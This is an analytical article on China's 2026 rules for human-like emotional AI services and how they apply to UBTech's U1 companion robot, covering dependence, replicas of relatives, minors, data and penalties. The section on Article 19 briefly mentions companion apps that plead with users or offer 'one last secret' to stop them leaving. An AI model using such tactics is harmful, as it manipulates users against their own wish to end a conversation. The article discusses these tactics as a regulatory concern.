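China's Interim Measures bar companies from running human-like AI services with the aim of replacing users' social lives. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and four other central bodies, including the industry and police ministries, issued the measures on 10 April 2026, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. UBTech had the final text more than eleven weeks before it launched the U1. The measures took effect on 15 July, before any customer received one of the robots.

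A CAC official praised the use of such services in education and elderly care but also noted growing concern about their effect on mental well-being, according to CGTN (2026). Both views appear in the rules, which the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated in full into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*. Article 6 encourages companies to provide companionship for the elderly, while most of the other 31 articles limit how they may do so.

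### Does a robot count as a service?

The Measures apply to AI that offers continuing emotional interaction to the public in China and can "simulate the personality traits, thinking patterns, and communication styles of natural persons" (English wording from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals). They exempt customer service, work assistant, teaching and research tools if these involve no continuing emotional interaction. They don't mention robots. The CAC's draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered "products or services", but the final text covers only services, so a manufacturer could try to argue that it sells a product.

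The lawyer Zhu Junchao thinks that argument would probably fail. He told 胡 that a physical robot is only a means of delivering the service. In his view, the rules apply because the interaction is ongoing, human-like, emotional and generated by AI. They would very likely cover a robot that remembers its user's preferences, simulates a personality, recognises moods and offers comfort unprompted, so that it comes to resemble a lover, relative or friend.

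Zhu's reading makes sense, because otherwise a company could escape the rules by putting its chatbot in a robot. The question matters less for UBTech than for some makers, since people could already talk to the U1's characters in the UWorld app, which looks like an ordinary companion service. The robot itself meets each of Zhu's conditions, and several of its features trigger specific duties under the rules.

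| U1 feature | Article | What follows for UBTech |
|---|---|---|
| Characters with their own manner | 2 | the U1 simulates a personality, so it is probably covered |
| Memory of past conversations | 2, 16 | the relationship is continuing, and owners must be able to copy and delete the record |
| Mood recognition | 13 | the robot must calm an owner in extreme distress, and UBTech must step in if a life is in danger |
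| Speaking without a wake word | 19 | it must stop promptly when the owner asks |
| Lifelike face and voice | 18 | UBTech must make clear that the owner is dealing with AI |
| Touch and movement | none | other safety rules apply |

UBTech's preference for the term "emotional companionship" over "partner" makes little legal difference. Article 2 of the Measures lists emotional care, companionship and support as examples of what the rules cover, and the Measures don't forbid virtual partners for adults.

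Whether the rules apply depends on a robot's use as well as its design. A U1 Pro that greets buyers in one of Yongda's car showrooms is probably exempt as customer service. If Yongda rents the same machine to a customer who talks to it every evening, the exemption no longer applies.

### Dependence and damage to relationships

Article 8 contains the rule closest to the public argument. A provider may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships. The translation and the Chinese wording 谢 quotes both put all three in one clause, so a regulator might have to prove all three. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives, which would make a breach much easier to prove.

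On the narrower reading, the rule wouldn't cover a woman who prefers her robot and calls her sister less often. She isn't dependent, and UBTech may have done nothing to discourage her from calling. The draft was broader here because it prohibited services that damage relationships, whether or not the company had induced dependence.

Article 10 bars providers from having the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence through their service. The rule applies to UBTech but leaves owners free to live with a robot and have no human contact. It would be hard to enforce without internal documents, since few companies announce such goals. Zhou advertises the robot as easier company than people, but he has not said that it should replace them.

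Providers must also be able to warn of over-reliance, and when they find that a user tends towards excessive dependence or addiction, they must remind the user conspicuously that the replies come from AI. Someone who paid 119,800 yuan for a robot already knows this, so the reminder is an odd remedy. The rule also works only if companies can detect dependence, and researchers' questionnaires do not reliably distinguish dependent users from attached ones.

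Article 19 requires providers to let users end a session easily, including by voice or keyword, and bars them from continuing the conversation to keep users from leaving. Companion apps that respond to a goodbye by pleading or offering to share one last secret would have trouble complying if a goodbye counts as a request to stop. The U1 can speak without being prompted, so the rule should mean that it has to stay quiet when its owner tells it to.

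The rules are most demanding in an emergency. If a user is clearly at risk of suicide or another threat to life, or faces serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. UBTech's robot therefore can't keep all conversation data on the device. It has to send out at least an alert, and buyers should know before they purchase the robot what would trigger one.

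### What changed after the draft

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the December draft as aimed at addiction and other psychological harms. The final text keeps that aim, but the CAC softened several duties and tightened others.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | no services that damage them | no catering that induces dependence and damages them |
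| After two hours' continuous use | remind the user to pause | remind the user to watch the time, every two hours |
| Imitating an old person's relatives | prohibited | no such ban |
| Virtual partners or relatives for minors | guardian's consent for emotional company | prohibited |
| Clear risk of suicide | a person takes over the conversation | the provider helps and alerts a contact |
| Fines set by the Measures | none | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

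The final text keeps the two-hour reminder but drops the instruction to stop. The provider can deliver the reminder in conversation, which suits a robot with no screen. Mrs Lin, who talks to her U1 for two hours after dinner on weekdays, wouldn't hear one on those days, but she would hear one each on Saturday and Sunday, when she talks for three hours. Few owners would hear more than two in a sitting, because the battery lasts four hours at most.

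The meaning of continuous use is also unclear for a machine that listens whenever it is on. An owner might read for an hour with the robot beside her and exchange six sentences with it. She may never reach two hours if only conversation counts, but if all the time the robot is on counts, it will interrupt people who are hardly using it.

### Replicas of relatives

The draft would have barred providers from imitating an elderly user's relatives or other specific people connected to that user. A robot made to look and sound like an elderly widow's late husband, for example, would clearly have been prohibited. The rule would have stopped much of UBTech's plan to give away 100 replicas, since old people living alone are among the intended recipients.

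The final Article 15 only requires companies to guide old people towards healthy use, point out the risks prominently and respond quickly to their questions and calls for help. UBTech announced its replicas in June, when it could already see that the ban had been dropped. The rules therefore allow the company to imitate a dead husband for his 75-year-old widow, as long as it meets the other requirements.

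Article 14 prohibits virtual relatives and partners for anyone under 18, even with a parent's consent. UBTech would break this rule if it gave a replica of an absent mother to one of the separated children on its list of recipients.

Other laws still protect the person the robot copies. China's Civil Code generally requires consent to use a living person's likeness, and it lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over misuse of the likeness. So the widow's permission may not protect UBTech from a claim by her husband's son. The CAC has also consulted on rules for digital humans. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) places them between chatbots and physical robots in a layered set of controls.

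The age categories leave out some vulnerable people. A 52-year-old mother who has lost her only child gets no special protection because she is neither a minor nor old. Yet she may be in more danger from a replica than a happy 80-year-old man. 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for sorting vulnerable users too crudely and propose considering their mental state. That would suit bereaved people better, but UBTech would have to ask customers about their mental health before a sale.

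### Children and private conversations

The ban on virtual partners for minors responds to a worry that children will get used to relationships that always indulge them. A People's Daily Online commentary, *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* (2026), argued that children might lose social skills and be unable to cope when a real relationship hurt them. It added that existing youth modes were often a formality because apps did not require proof of identity.

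Article 14 requires every provider to have a minor mode, with options such as time limits, regular reminders of reality and parental controls. In *“优必选们”急需打补丁*, Huxiu reporter 陈玉立 (2026) found no public description of a minor mode for the U1 as of 13 July. UBTech's shop on JD.com replied that the robot had none. Article 14 has no exception for products meant for adults, so it applies even if UBTech doesn't sell to minors. Children will also encounter a robot kept in their family's living room.

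陈玉立 also asked the shop whether owners could delete past conversations. The staff didn't know and said they would need to confirm. UBTech's launch release had promised owners that right, so the staff may have been badly briefed. 陈玉立 asked two days before the Measures took effect and two months before deliveries began, so the exchange doesn't establish a breach. But it suggests that UBTech had put more work into presenting the robot than into explaining owners' rights.

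The final rules on training data are looser than the draft. Under the draft, UBTech would have needed separate consent before training its models on any of a user's interaction data. Under the final rules, it needs that consent only for interaction data that count as sensitive personal information, such as health details. Zhou has said that UBTech lacks data for its emotional AI model, so the company has a reason to want its customers' conversations.

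Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, wants consent for training to be separate and prominent. He told Legal Daily, in *“机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), that buying or activating a robot does not give permanent permission for everything. He also wants cameras and microphones to show clearly when they are on and to be easy to switch off. Being able to switch them off easily may protect the owner of a robot that needs no wake word better than a long privacy policy.

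### What a breach would cost

A provider that breaks the Measures faces penalties under other laws where those apply. If none apply, regulators can issue a warning and order the provider to correct the violation. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation has harmed someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan.

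These sums are small for UBTech. The most it could pay in a serious case without physical harm is less than the price of one U1 Lite. Misusing personal data could cost far more, because China's personal information law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's revenue. For UBTech, 5 percent would be about 100 million yuan.

An order to stop the service would hurt the company most, but people who had grown attached to the robot would no longer be able to talk with it. Article 20 requires a provider to tell users before it ends a service, or to publish a notice promptly if it can't. It sets no minimum notice period and doesn't require an offline version.

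### Promises from the industry

On 4 July, eleven days before the rules took effect, a humanoid robot industry forum and the China Machinery Industry Federation published their joint statement on companion robots. The forum isn't fully independent of government. IT之家 (2026), in *规范引导情感陪伴人形机器人健康发展，两协会联合倡议*, reported that the Chinese Institute of Electronics and others founded it in 2023 under the industry ministry's guidance.

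The statement calls on companies to consider safety and ethics at every stage from design to advertising, protect personal data and prevent injuries. It is also partly a plan to improve robots and sell more of them, since it calls for more investment in core technology, practical uses and shared industry platforms, according to the summary in 第一财经's *两协会联合倡议* (2026).

The statement has much less about relationships. The published summaries mention no limits on use, no checks for dependence and no study of what happens to owners' friendships. A robot could meet every request in those summaries and still take up all its owner's evenings. The statement is also voluntary, and the summaries mention no penalty for ignoring it.

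Some in the industry seem uneasy about companion robots in general. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center endorsed the statement the same day, but stressed that the fundamental purpose of humanoids is in high-end equipment and advanced manufacturing, according to 北京商报's *北京人形机器人创新中心发布关于规范和引导情感陪伴人形机器人发展的倡议响应* (2026).

### How independent is UBTech's ethics committee?

UBTech says it began building its ethics oversight system in 2023. It now has a technology ethics committee, which oversees the panel of legal experts that Yan Jianguo chairs. Yan also heads the legal affairs committee of the Jiusan Society, one of the eight minor parties China permits alongside the Communist Party. UBTech told Luo that outside experts would independently review its technology and products and make its oversight more transparent.

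UBTech presents its ethics committee as a voluntary step ahead of its competitors, but China's 2026 rules on AI ethics may have required it. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up such committees and review the work. Some high-risk projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need expert review. The U1 could plausibly need one because it is built to change its owner's mood, but UBTech hasn't announced that the robot has been through such a review.

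Yan has a career and reputation outside the company, which makes him harder to pressure than an employee. But UBTech chose him, and nothing in the launch coverage suggests that his panel can delay a product or publish a criticism without the company's approval. The panel's expertise is in law, while the main worries about the U1 are psychological. A published opinion on the replicas, ideally one that made UBTech change something, would be much better evidence of independence than Yan's title.

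### Should owners have a time limit?

Several people in the debate wanted more than the Measures require. Guo Baozhe proposed a daily time limit, reminders to call one's family, and protected time for human contact. The industry commentator Chen Songqing, quoted in 羊城晚报's *仅限成年人购买及使用* (2026), suggested setting recommended hours of use and showing restraint in late-night conversations that seem too human.

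辛艳艳 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, contrasts American law, which largely leaves artificial intimacy to the user's choice, with China's approach of regulating it for the sake of social relationships. California, for instance, requires break reminders every three hours for users known to be minors, whereas China requires them every two hours for everybody. Regulators don't limit how long adults watch television alone, and it isn't obvious why talking to a robot should be different.

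Respect for choice is not a reason to oppose most of the Measures, however, because people have more control over their lives with the robot if they can easily leave a conversation, delete its record and refuse to have it used for training. It is a much stronger objection to Guo's daily cap, which could deprive a housebound man with no family of his only conversation that day. Nobody can say after how many hours the cap should apply, since people in the longer trials mostly used their chatbots for less than half an hour a day.

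The objection is weaker for someone who is already dependent, because she may want to use the robot less and be unable to. UBTech could let owners set their own time limit and delay any increase until the next day. Mrs Lin could then set a two-hour limit on Sunday morning and be unable to raise it that night. This would help people who want to cut down without restricting anyone else.

The reminder to call one's family takes almost no effort to provide and would be harmless for many owners, but it would be cruel to a couple whose only child has died. Owners should be able to choose whom the robot mentions or switch the reminder off. UBTech would also have to resist making the reminder easy to ignore, particularly if the company starts to earn money from continued use.

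### Enforcement since July

Companies closed the chatbot personas that users had built before regulators needed to act. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its own on 30 June. Just Security reports that Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest chatbot apps, announced in early July that they would do the same, and did so around the 15th. Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March, and Qwen had 166 million. Some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, and others mourned a companion they had come to see as a lover.

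The Measures don't prohibit such characters for adults, so the platforms went further than required. 互联网江湖 (2026), in *AI陪伴市场“分化*, points to the cost of checking so many conversations for features that earned little money. UBTech, which was taking reservations for the U1 in the same weeks, couldn't pull back in the same way because companionship is the robot's main selling point.

The retreat was also uneven. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed users to its separate companion app, Maoxiang, and smaller apps kept operating. Maoxiang's mode for minors offers only four characters: three teachers or tutors and a homework helper. But its privacy policy said only that the company "may" verify a user's age, and a child can register with an adult's phone number.

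UBTech should have filed a safety assessment with the provincial regulator when it launched its service, however many users it had. Article 23 lists what the assessment must cover, including hours of use, users' ages and the handling of emergencies. Emotional dependence isn't a separate item, as Just Security points out, so a company could complete the assessment without measuring the harm that the rules emphasise most.

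Press coverage up to early December mentions no penalty against UBTech and no official ruling on whether the U1 falls under the Measures. The industry ministry has issued a 2026 framework of standards for humanoid robots, but 段 and colleagues say it deals with physical safety and responsibility. In late July, Zhang told Legal Daily that companion robots still needed more detailed standards, clearer liability and actual enforcement. He also wanted to bar advertisers from promising that a robot can replace family affection or cure loneliness.
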